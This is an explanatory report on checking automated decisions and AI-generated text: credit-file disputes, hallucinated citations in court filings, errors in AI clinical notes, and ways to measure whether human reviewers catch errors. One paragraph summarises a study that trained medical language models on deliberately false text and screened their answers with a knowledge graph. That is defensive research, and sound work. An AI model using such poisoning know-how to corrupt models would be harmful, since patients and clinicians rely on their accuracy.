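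5. The agency updates the file or leaves it as it is, normally within 30 days of receiving the dispute, and then has five business days to send the result.

Suppose Anna Berg disputed a telephone bill listed as unpaid in her credit record. If the telephone company had recorded her payment but failed to tell the credit agency, a clerk who checked the company's accounts would find the mistake. But if the company had credited her payment to another customer, its accounts would still show a debt. The clerk would confirm the wrong entry, and only her bank statement could show that she had paid.

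The law requires furnishers to do more than compare an entry with their own accounts. National Law Review's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Disputes* describes the case of Ramones, whose report listed 19 of his father's medical debts. A debt collector repeatedly confirmed them without reading the messages attached to his disputes, although father and son had different identifying details. A jury awarded him $80,000 for the harm and $700,000 in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $475,000.

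### Whether the reinvestigation is real

Critics argue that the agencies accept whatever the furnisher replies without checking it. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the reply without review in the vast majority of disputes, even when it held documents that contradicted the reply. Equifax's staff didn't look at most of the documents that people uploaded, and the company rejected some reliable ones because they showed only part of an account number. Some of its letters told people both that the entry was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it.

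Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty and change its procedures, but it neither admitted nor denied these findings. In January 2025 the CFPB also sued Experian over what it called "sham investigations". Experian denies the claims, and the two sides were exchanging evidence by 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

Staffing figures make the criticism plausible. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million entries in 2021. If they had reviewed every entry, each working 2,000 hours that year, they would have had about 32 seconds per entry. Automation must have handled many of them, and TransUnion says it has since hired more people.

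The agencies' own records also raise doubts. In the CFPB's annual report, about 90% of people who complained about errors said they had already disputed them. Experian's records showed an earlier dispute at least as often as complainants reported one, but Equifax's showed one for only about 37% of complainants and TransUnion's for about 30%. The agencies must also report whether their first investigation found that the furnisher had made an error, and only Equifax had recorded any such findings. The other two probably didn't record them, since it is hard to believe that no furnisher made an error in the disputes they handled.

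Information deleted after a successful dispute may reappear. Under Equifax's rules, a deleted debt could return if a new debt collector bought it and reported it again, because the new entry no longer exactly matched the deleted one. In the FTC's follow-up study, however, a deleted entry had returned after a year for only two of 202 people, which suggests that this flaw in the rules affected few people, at least at that time.

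The industry replies that most credit reports are accurate and that the dispute process is sound. CDIA blames most of the rise in complaints on credit-repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries, including true ones. The CFPB now also says that bots and these firms have flooded its complaint system. By the end of 2013, the industry had improved e-OSCAR so that furnishers receive people's documents and must look at them before replying.

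Mass complaints are a real problem, but they don't justify ignoring a document that contradicts the furnisher. They may make careful review more important, since reviewers who expect nearly every dispute to be baseless are likely to miss the genuine ones. The CFPB and a House subcommittee also found that the agencies' methods for spotting third-party complaints had led them to dismiss legitimate complaints.

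Supervision seems to affect how often complaints succeed. According to ProPublica, Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints made through the CFPB in the customer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025, when the government was cutting back the CFPB. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had just accepted the order, had no similar fall. All three presumably faced the same credit-repair firms, so these firms are unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, a complaint resolved in the customer's favour doesn't prove that the record was wrong.

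### Accuracy and rectification under the GDPR

In the EU, Anna Berg could take her bank statement to the telephone company, the credit agency or the bank. Article 5 of the GDPR requires each organisation that controls personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to be able to show that it does so. Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay.

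| | US Fair Credit Reporting Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Normally 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends more evidence | Normally one month to respond, with two more for complex cases |
| Use of the entry during the dispute | The agency may keep reporting it | The person can demand that the organisation restrict its use |
| Missing information | Lenders generally choose whether to report an account | The person can have incomplete data completed, depending on its purpose |
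| Earlier recipients | The agency informs recent recipients if the person asks | The organisation informs every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

The GDPR's rule on recipients would help Anna Berg because the bank would learn of the correction without her having to ask. The rule doesn't by itself require the bank to reconsider the loan.

In *Deldits* (March 2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered how much proof a person must provide to have a record corrected. The Hungarian asylum register had recorded a refugee's gender wrongly. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but it couldn't demand proof of surgery. By the same reasoning, a European credit agency would find it hard to justify rejecting a genuine bank statement just because part of the account number was missing.

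A score is harder to correct than a bill. The 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities apply the right of rectification to scores and profiles as well as to the data behind them. But in one of their examples, software places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. That profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never becomes ill, because it indicated only that illness was more likely. Anna Berg can have the default removed and the score recalculated, but she can't prove a low score wrong by promising to repay.

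### Whether Article 10 covers the database a system searches

Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality standards for the "training, validation and testing data sets" behind high-risk systems. These must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Under the Act, training data is used to fit a model's parameters, validation data to evaluate and tune the model, and testing data to confirm its performance before it goes on the market. The credit file that a system looks up when Anna Berg applies does not normally belong to any of these data sets.

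Article 10 can cover a database for a time if the provider also uses it to test the system. The rule would then apply to the entries used in the test, but not to a telephone bill added two years later.

The Act's wording makes a broader reading of Article 10 difficult, although one could argue for it because a system that depends on a database can do as much harm through a wrong entry as through bad training data. The recital that explains the article uses the same three terms, and where the Act does refer to a reference database, in the logging rule for biometric identification, it does so explicitly. Even that rule sets no standard for what the database contains.

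Based on its text alone, Article 10 of the EU AI Act probably does not apply to a database that a system only searches while in use. No court has had a real chance to settle the question, because the duties for credit, hiring and biometric systems haven't started yet. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 discuss reference databases to determine which biometric systems are high-risk, which is a separate matter from the quality of the databases' entries.

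Article 26(4) comes closer, because it requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act defines input data broadly enough to include a credit file that the system retrieves, although the logging rule treats the input and the reference database separately. Even on the broad reading, data can meet this standard without being correct, since a record of an unpaid bill is relevant to a loan application even if the applicant has paid the bill.

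For personal data, the GDPR's duty of accuracy fills much of this gap. It doesn't apply to a database of drug interactions, which contains facts about medicines rather than people. If an entry is wrong, a hospital has to rely on medical-device law, if it covers the software, or on its contract with the publisher.

### What "checked" should mean

A bank or hospital that claims to have checked an output against a record should be able to trace the entry to its source. For Anna Berg's bill, the officer needs the telephone company's name, the invoice number and the date of its last report, because the words "recent default" alone don't show whom to call.

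Each entry needs an owner, a named organisation or department with the duty and the power to correct it. Without one, a bank can refer a customer who disputes an entry to the credit agency, which then asks the telephone company that reported it. The company replies with a two-digit code, and the dispute is closed without anyone having looked at the customer's bank statement.

A correction has to reach the source of the error. If a bank removes a mistaken default only from its own copy, the next delivery from the agency will bring it back. The CFPB found a similar problem at Equifax, where bulk files from furnishers could overwrite entries Equifax had already corrected.

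An entry needs both the date of an event and the date it was entered in the database. Suppose Anna Berg paid her debt on 12 March, the bank refused her credit on 20 May and the agency recorded the payment on 3 June. If the entry gave only the payment date, it would look to a reviewer in July as if the bank's officer had ignored the payment. The recording date shows that the officer couldn't have known about it from the file.

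Deleting an error completely can make it harder to catch if it returns. Equifax sometimes removed an entry without keeping any record of it, so its software couldn't recognise the same error when it came back. It is usually better to hide the entry from lenders and keep a restricted note of what was wrong. The UK's data protection regulator similarly allows medical records to keep a mistaken diagnosis, as long as they also clearly show the correct one.

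Even a complete history of a credit file may not show what the lender received. Between 17 March and 6 April 2022, Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores for perhaps 4 million people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). The cause was test code on a live server, according to the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. Equifax says the underlying files never changed and that fewer than 300,000 scores moved by 25 points or more. It denies wrongdoing, and the settlement still needs final court approval.

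A lender that opened one of those files in May 2022 would have found nothing wrong with it. Only a saved copy of the score it received in March could show why it had refused the loan. Lenders should therefore keep the score and the file as they arrived, with the date and time, instead of a link to a record that may change.

Such a copy takes up little space, but it contains personal data, so the bank should restrict access to it and delete it once the period for complaints and legal claims ends. In Colorado, businesses will have to keep the records that show their compliance for at least three years, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). For a drug-interaction database, a hospital can record just the version number and the date of the search, as long as the publisher keeps old versions.

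## Checking generated text against its sources

Text generated from correct records can still be wrong. For example, the model that drafts Anna Berg's refusal letter could give the wrong reason for the refusal. The loan officer can catch this error, but checking a letter is a different task from checking a score.

A score is a single output, but a page of text may contain dozens of claims, any of which can be wrong. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences to evaluate AI-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) and that 44% of these were serious enough to affect a patient's care. If hallucinations occur at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes contain at least one. A doctor would read about 67 other sentences for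 each hallucinated one, and people tend to miss errors that rare.

Fluent wording can hide a false claim. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a British patient whose MRI report contained the words "null demyelination", meaning that the scan showed no damage to the coating of the nerves. An AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination, which can be a sign of multiple sclerosis. The sentence in the record is good English, so a reader would have to check the MRI report to find the error.

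Omissions are still the hardest errors to find, because working out what a text lacks can take nearly as long as writing it.

### Existence, support and validity

When a text cites a source, the reviewer needs to know whether the source exists, supports the claim, and is still valid.

Checking that a source exists takes the least effort. A lawyer can look up a case by name and number in a minute. To check that the source supports the claim, the lawyer has to read enough of the ruling to see whether the judge was stating the law or describing an argument she went on to reject. Checking that a source is still valid requires information from outside it, because the text of a 1992 ruling won't show that a higher court overturned it thirty years later. Lawyers therefore use citators, services that list how later courts have treated a case. Doctors have a similar problem with withdrawn studies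 and superseded guidelines.

Most of the errors that courts have caught involve sources that do not exist. LawDistrict, a legal documents company, analysed 3,609 errors in court filings that used AI. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were invented cases, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

Outdated law rarely appears in such counts. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that it contains about 1,500 instances of invented case law, but only about 30 of outdated advice and 15 of repealed laws. Perhaps AI tools rarely cite outdated law, but courts may also miss it more often than invented law, because a search for an overturned case will still find it.

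### The steps of an automated check

Software can do part of this work. A typical checker has four steps:

1. It splits the text into claims that can each be true or false. "Mr Holm, 58, has had a cough for ten days" contains two.
2. For each claim, it searches a trusted collection, such as a patient's record or a library of court rulings, for the most relevant passages. The search may compare words, or it may turn sentences into lists of numbers and find the closest ones, much as a face search does with photographs.
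3. A language model compares the claim with these passages and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the passages neither confirm nor contradict it.
4. A person receives the contradicted and unsupported claims, ideally with the passages beside them.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a checker for hospital text that uses the patient's electronic record as its collection.

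Each step can fail. Splitting a text can separate a claim from a condition in the sentence before it. A search can miss the right passage or return only half of it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation in which a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the AI-written note recorded the splint as applied. A checker that retrieved only the sentence proposing the splint would have found support for it.

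A checker's accuracy depends as much on its collection of sources as on its software. The checker will flag true claims if the collection is incomplete and pass false claims that repeat the collection's mistakes.

### Precision and recall in a short clinical note

Precision and recall measure how well a checker works. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags.

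Suppose a patient phones his doctor about a cough. Software transcribes the call and drafts a note with seven claims, and a checker compares the claims with the transcript.

| Claim in the note | What the transcript contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He is 58 | He gives his age | Supported |
| Cough for ten days | "About ten days now" | Supported |
| No fever | "No temperature" | Supported |
| Takes ramipril 5 mg daily | "Just my blood pressure tablet" | Unsupported |
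| Chest clear on examination | Nothing | Unsupported |
| Doctor prescribed doxycycline | The doctor names the drug | Supported |
| To call again in a week if no better | The doctor tells him to | Supported |

The checker flagged two claims. The ramipril is correct, because the software took it from Holm's medical record. The examination is invented, since nobody can listen to a chest by telephone. Only one of the two flagged claims is false, so precision is 50%. Recall is 100%, because the checker flagged the note's only false claim.

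But Holm also told the doctor that he is allergic to penicillin, and the note leaves this out. Another doctor who relies on the note could prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The checker has missed this omission and found only one of the note's two errors.

Giving the checker access to Holm's medical record would remove the false alarm about ramipril. To find the missing allergy, the checker has to work in the opposite direction, listing the important facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the study by Fox and colleagues, found that AI checkers are poor at noticing what a note lacks, but asking a separate question about each fact recovers much of the loss. The method still fails if the note mentions the fact in the wrong place, for example if the allergy is missing from the allergy list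 but appears in passing under the treatment plan. Someone also has to decide which facts are important enough to list, because a good note leaves out most of what people say in a consultation.

In longer texts, even an accurate checker raises many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that the checker flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 67 claims, of which 18 are wrong, so its precision is only 27%. The checker is still useful if it lets a reviewer find 18 of the 20 errors by reading 67 claims instead of 1,000, but not if the reviewer would otherwise have read everything carefully. In that case, the reviewer may take the 933 unflagged claims to be correct and miss errors among them.

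### How often citations support the text

In 2023, companies began to sell legal research tools that search a database of cases before writing an answer. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, should prevent invented cases because the model works from real documents. Some companies advertised that it eliminated or avoided hallucinations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), a Stanford University study, tested these claims on tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools did better than GPT-4, a general chatbot model, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. In one answer, the LexisNexis tool applied the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case exists and did set out that test, so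 a reader could have caught the error only by checking whether the case was still good law.

These rates describe products from 2024, although UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quoted them in June 2026. Such tools have done better in later tests. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic assignments. Students who used a tool that retrieved legal sources produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those who used a general reasoning model produced more. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that three legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% on a set of legal questions, compared with 69% for lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results don't show how much their tools have improved.

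Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models 800 common health questions and checked whether the sources the models cited supported each statement. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. An unsupported statement may still be true, so these figures don't measure how often the medical advice was wrong. The team used GPT-4o itself to judge whether the sources supported the statements, but doctors agreed with its judgments nearly nine times in ten. Newer models probably cite better, but confirming that would require measuring citation support separately from accuracy.

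A checker can also compare text with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked terms, such as "metformin" and "type 2 diabetes" joined by "treats". Daniel Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They trained models on deliberately false medical text, then screened the models' answers for medical relationships missing from the graph. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.7%, so about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

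The graph was separate from the models' training data, so the false text that had corrupted the models couldn't affect the check. But a graph of general medical facts can't be used to check whether Karl Holm takes ramipril, and checking against it could flag a correct statement about a treatment approved last month.

### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

Ambient AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are now common. A clinician normally has to review and sign each note. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model proposed possible errors, and two models from different developers then tried to refute the important ones. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

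Some of the surviving errors were dangerous. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The scribes had no access to patient records, which made errors such as invented names more likely. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

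The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instructions to the reviewing model with lenient ones, the share of proposed errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. In blind tests, two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors that the model had confirmed. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, so either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to accept whatever a checker shows them. A hospital that compares scribes by their advertised error rates should therefore ask who counted the errors and under what instructions.

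The results of other studies vary as widely. Biro and colleagues (2025) found errors, most often omissions, in 70% of 44 draft notes from two products. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which doctors reported omissions in 18% of 356 notes from their own practice and hallucinations in 11.5%. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, doctors in a Stanford trial of AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays reported omissions in 25% of 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm. In both the pilot and the Stanford trial, doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates could be higher.

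Notes written by people contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) reports that notes by 18 human note takers scored higher than notes by 11 AI scribes in each of five standard cases. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3.

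The important measure of verification is how many errors clinicians correct before they sign. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial that measured this for 58 AI-drafted documents in a children's emergency department. Clinicians edited 48 of the drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

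A doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation is easier to miss because it is a real medical term in a plausible place. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. The 27% detection rate for abbreviations is close to the one third of errors that doctors caught in the patient-message experiment. These are small numbers from one hospital, and reviewers judged that none of the discrepancies in the final records would have serious consequences.

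Edits were again a poor measure of checking, since clinicians changed 83% of the drafts but corrected just over half of these 44 errors. Many edits are unrelated to accuracy. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also rewrite drafts to suit their specialty's habits or meet billing and legal requirements.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Court filings are the clearest example of a named professional being held responsible for unchecked text. A lawyer signs the filing, the opposing side has a reason to check it, and everyone can agree on whether a cited case exists.

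The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers cited at least six rulings that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for the rulings, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for standing by the cases after others had questioned them than for the original mistake.

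Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom by late October.

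Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database can't provide an error rate, because it generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts miss many hallucinations, don't mention others in their decisions, and often don't publish those decisions where researchers can find them. The fall in 2026 could also mean errors have become subtler. About 60% of the American cases in LawDistrict's analysis involved people representing themselves, so many of these filings never had a professional reviewer.

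The leading English ruling is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025. A junior barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using generative AI to write the document that cited them, but the court rejected her explanation. It found grounds for contempt proceedings but decided against them, partly because of her inexperience, and referred her to her regulator.

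In the second case, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator too, because lawyers are responsible for the citations they put before a court, even when someone else found them.

The court also held the lawyers' managers responsible. It told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures against such filings, and warned that judges would examine at future hearings whether they had. A bank or hospital rarely has to show that it took similar measures with its own reviewers, because the law usually requires only that it assign someone competent.

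Penalties in the United States vary widely. Cringely (2026) reports in *The Cases That Don’t Exist* that a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $30,000 in spring 2026 for briefs with more than two dozen invented citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. Some courts only issue a warning. Even the prestigious Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in April 2026 for about three dozen errors in a filing.

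In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule clearly covers existence and quotations. It is less clear whether a lawyer breaches it by citing a real case with the right page number if a later court has overturned that case.

### What AI checkers catch

The cheapest checks need little or no AI. Software can look up every cited case in a complete legal database and search the original ruling for the exact words of each quotation. Invented cases and false quotations made up 73% of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis, so a law firm could catch most such errors this way at very low cost. Charlotin has built a reference checker. A bank could avoid one error in Anna Berg's letter even more simply, by having software copy the reason for refusal from its system and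 letting the language model write only the rest.

Judging whether a passage supports a claim needs a language model or a person. Fox and colleagues report that the best version of a checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in hospital summaries. High agreement can be misleading, because if 90% of the statements were supported, a checker that labelled everything "supported" would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time and catch no errors.

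A checker is much less useful if it has the same weaknesses as the writer. One of the lawyers in *Mata* had asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real, and it answered that they were. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misleading, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Neither lawyer compared the AI's answer with the rulings.

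Checking with a model from another company helps only partly, because developers train their models on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model can still catch the first model's random errors, but it may well share a common misconception.

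Errors in a source that the AI and the checker share are a bigger problem, because even a perfect checker can't correct them. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which the interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting what the patient said, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. A checker that compared these notes with the interpreter's English would label the mistakes "supported". To find them, it would need a separate translation of the patient's words.

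## How to tell whether a review works

In the test of the two AI scribes, researchers could count the mistakes that got through because they had planted them. A bank or hospital doesn't know which of its outputs are wrong, so it can't tell from its ordinary records whether its reviewers remove more errors than they add. Reviewers can easily add more errors than they remove, and this becomes more likely as the AI system improves.

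### When a review adds errors

A hypothetical bank's system makes 10,000 loan recommendations, 2% of them wrong. The bank's officers correct 60% of the wrong recommendations, but they also reverse 1% of the correct ones. They miss 80 of the 200 errors and introduce 98 new ones, which leaves 178 wrong decisions. At five minutes per case, the officers spend 833 hours to reduce the number of errors by 22, or about 38 hours per error.

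Now the bank buys a better model, and the officers go on working exactly as before.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 139 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20 | about 100 | about 120 |

With the best model in the table, the review more than doubles the number of errors. The officers have far fewer errors to catch but about as many correct recommendations that they can wrongly overturn (9,950 instead of 9,800).

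The share still wrong after the review is again e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f, where e is the error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. The review breaks even when the errors that the officers catch, ed, equal the errors that they introduce, (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives

e = f / (d + f)

For these officers, the break-even error rate is 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. If the model is wrong less often than that, the bank would make fewer errors by accepting every recommendation.

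Officers may change their habits when the model improves. They would probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which raises the break-even point. They might also override less once they trust the model, which lowers it. But if the model is wrong 0.5% of the time and the detection rate is unchanged, officers would have to wrongly override fewer than about one in 330 correct recommendations for the review to reduce errors. Reviewing fewer cases is probably easier. If the model can pick out 500 cases that contain 30 of the 50 errors, officers who review only those will catch 18 errors, introduce about five and leave 37 instead of 120.

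All this assumes that every error is equally harmful. If a missed error does k times as much harm as an introduced one, the break-even point becomes f/(kd + f). With k at 10, it falls from 1.6% to about 0.17%, and the review is worth having even with the best model in the table. A hospital could defend a k of 10 for dangerous doses, since a false override may mean only an unnecessary call to the pharmacist. That is much harder to defend for loans, where the bank and the applicant disagree about which errors are worse. Whoever chooses k should do so before seeing the results, because almost any review passes if k is large enough.

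A review can also serve purposes besides reducing errors. It gives Anna Berg somebody who can explain the refusal and answer for it, and an officer who reads many cases may notice a fault that affects all of them. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't necessarily require a person to check every case. A bank that justifies its review this way shouldn't tell customers that the review protects them from mistakes.

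### Signatures and reading times

A signature or log entry shows that someone used a particular account to approve a case at a particular time, but not whether they read anything. The evidence that rebuts Colorado's presumption shows more than this, but a manager can look at other information and still miss an error in the AI's output.

The time spent on each case is more useful, mainly for proving that a review didn't happen. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds was damaging even without evidence about individual claims, because nobody can read a patient's file that quickly. A long time proves much less, since an officer who has a case open for five minutes may be on the phone.

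Averages can also hide rushed reviews. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each of six difficult cases and ten seconds on each of the other 34 averages just over three minutes per case, which looks reasonable. The bank should look at the shortest reviews separately. It could also log whether the officer opened the applicant's bank statement. If he never opened it, he can't have found the payment there, though opening it doesn't prove that he compared it with the credit file.

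### What an override rate can show

Managers like override rates because software can calculate them without anyone knowing the right answers. The officers in the first example override 120 wrong recommendations and 98 correct ones, which is 2.18% of the total. If they overrode the same share at random, they would catch about four of the 200 errors and introduce about 214, leaving the bank with about 409 wrong decisions instead of 178.

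Poland's job centres show how little the rate explains. From 2014 to 2019, they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on personal data and interview answers. People in profile II could apply for a wide range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while those in profiles I and III had restricted access, so a wrong profile could deprive someone of important help. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) puts 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

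Job centre staff in Poland were allowed to change an unemployed person's profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz.

That rate would be reassuring if the profiles were nearly always right, but the staff don't seem to have thought they were. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of job centres called the profiling useless and 80% wanted it changed. Some centres may have objected because they had too little money to provide the help that came with a profile, though, rather than because the profiles were inaccurate.

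The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the Polish system as an example of one where staff can override the result but may lack the independence or confidence to do so. They may fear the consequences or defer to the system's apparent expertise, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish caseworkers, found that oversight depended on policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology as well as on individual psychology. Because the profile depended partly on interview answers, a caseworker could also have changed the result by recording an answer differently, which an override log would not show. The German loan officers did something similar when they re-entered applications until they passed.

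The low rate does limit what the staff could have achieved. If they changed fewer than 1% of profiles, they corrected fewer than 1%, even if every change was right. If 10% of profiles had been wrong, they would have caught less than a tenth of the errors, because the detection rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. An organisation that knows roughly how often its system is wrong can therefore sometimes show that its review is failing, but it can't use this calculation to show that the review is working.

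A high override rate is ambiguous too. In their 2011 guidance (FDIC version, 2024), US bank supervisors treat overrides as a sign that the model has limitations or isn't working as intended. They tell banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turn out. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

A bank can use repayment records to check only the loans it approved, because applicants it turned away have nothing to repay. An officer could turn down hundreds of good customers without any of those mistakes appearing in the bank's figures.

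In 2019, the UK's ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with the AI and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Under this sensible approach, frequent agreement would be a reason to investigate a reviewer, but not proof of rubber-stamping.

### Blind re-review

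Having a second person redo a random sample of finished cases is the most direct way for the bank to find out what reviewers miss in ordinary work. The second person decides each case from the evidence, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision. Comparing the recommendation with the two decisions gives estimates of the error rate, the detection rate and the false override rate.

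A reviewer's detection rate is hard to measure because errors are rare. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 1,000 cases contains about 20 errors. Suppose the first officer caught 12 of them. His detection rate in the sample is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At five minutes per case, the bank has spent 83 hours and still can't tell whether he is a good reviewer or a poor one. With an error rate of 0.5%, it would need 4,000 cases to find the same number of errors.

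A bank can make better use of the time by re-reviewing every override and only a sample of the agreements. The officers in the first example made 218 overrides, so checking all of them takes about 18 hours and shows how many were right. The errors they missed are all among the 9,782 recommendations they accepted. There is no quick way to find those errors, but a bank that samples only overrides won't find any of them.

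The re-reviewer also makes mistakes, which can make the first officer look much worse than he is. Suppose both catch 60% of errors and wrongly object to about 1% of correct recommendations, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases with 20 errors, the re-reviewer finds 12 errors and objects to about ten correct recommendations. The first officer overrode about seven of these 22 cases, so his detection rate appears to be about a third instead of 60%.

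If the first officer and the re-reviewer miss the same errors, for example because both see the same mistaken credit file, the bank will overestimate the share of errors its reviews catch. Re-reviewers should therefore get more time and better evidence than the first officer had, including the original documents and dated copies of the records as they stood at the time of the decision. A third person should settle the cases on which the two disagree.

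### Seeded errors

Planting wrong outputs in the queue avoids both the long search for rare errors and the argument about what the right answer was. For Anna Berg's bank, it could work like this:

1. The bank copies a closed application for which it knows the correct decision, and changes the name and other identifying details.
2. It adds one error that the evidence contradicts, such as a default on a bill that the bank statement shows as paid.
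3. The case appears in an officer's queue on an ordinary working day.
4. After he decides, the software removes the case before it can affect anyone and tells him whether he missed something.

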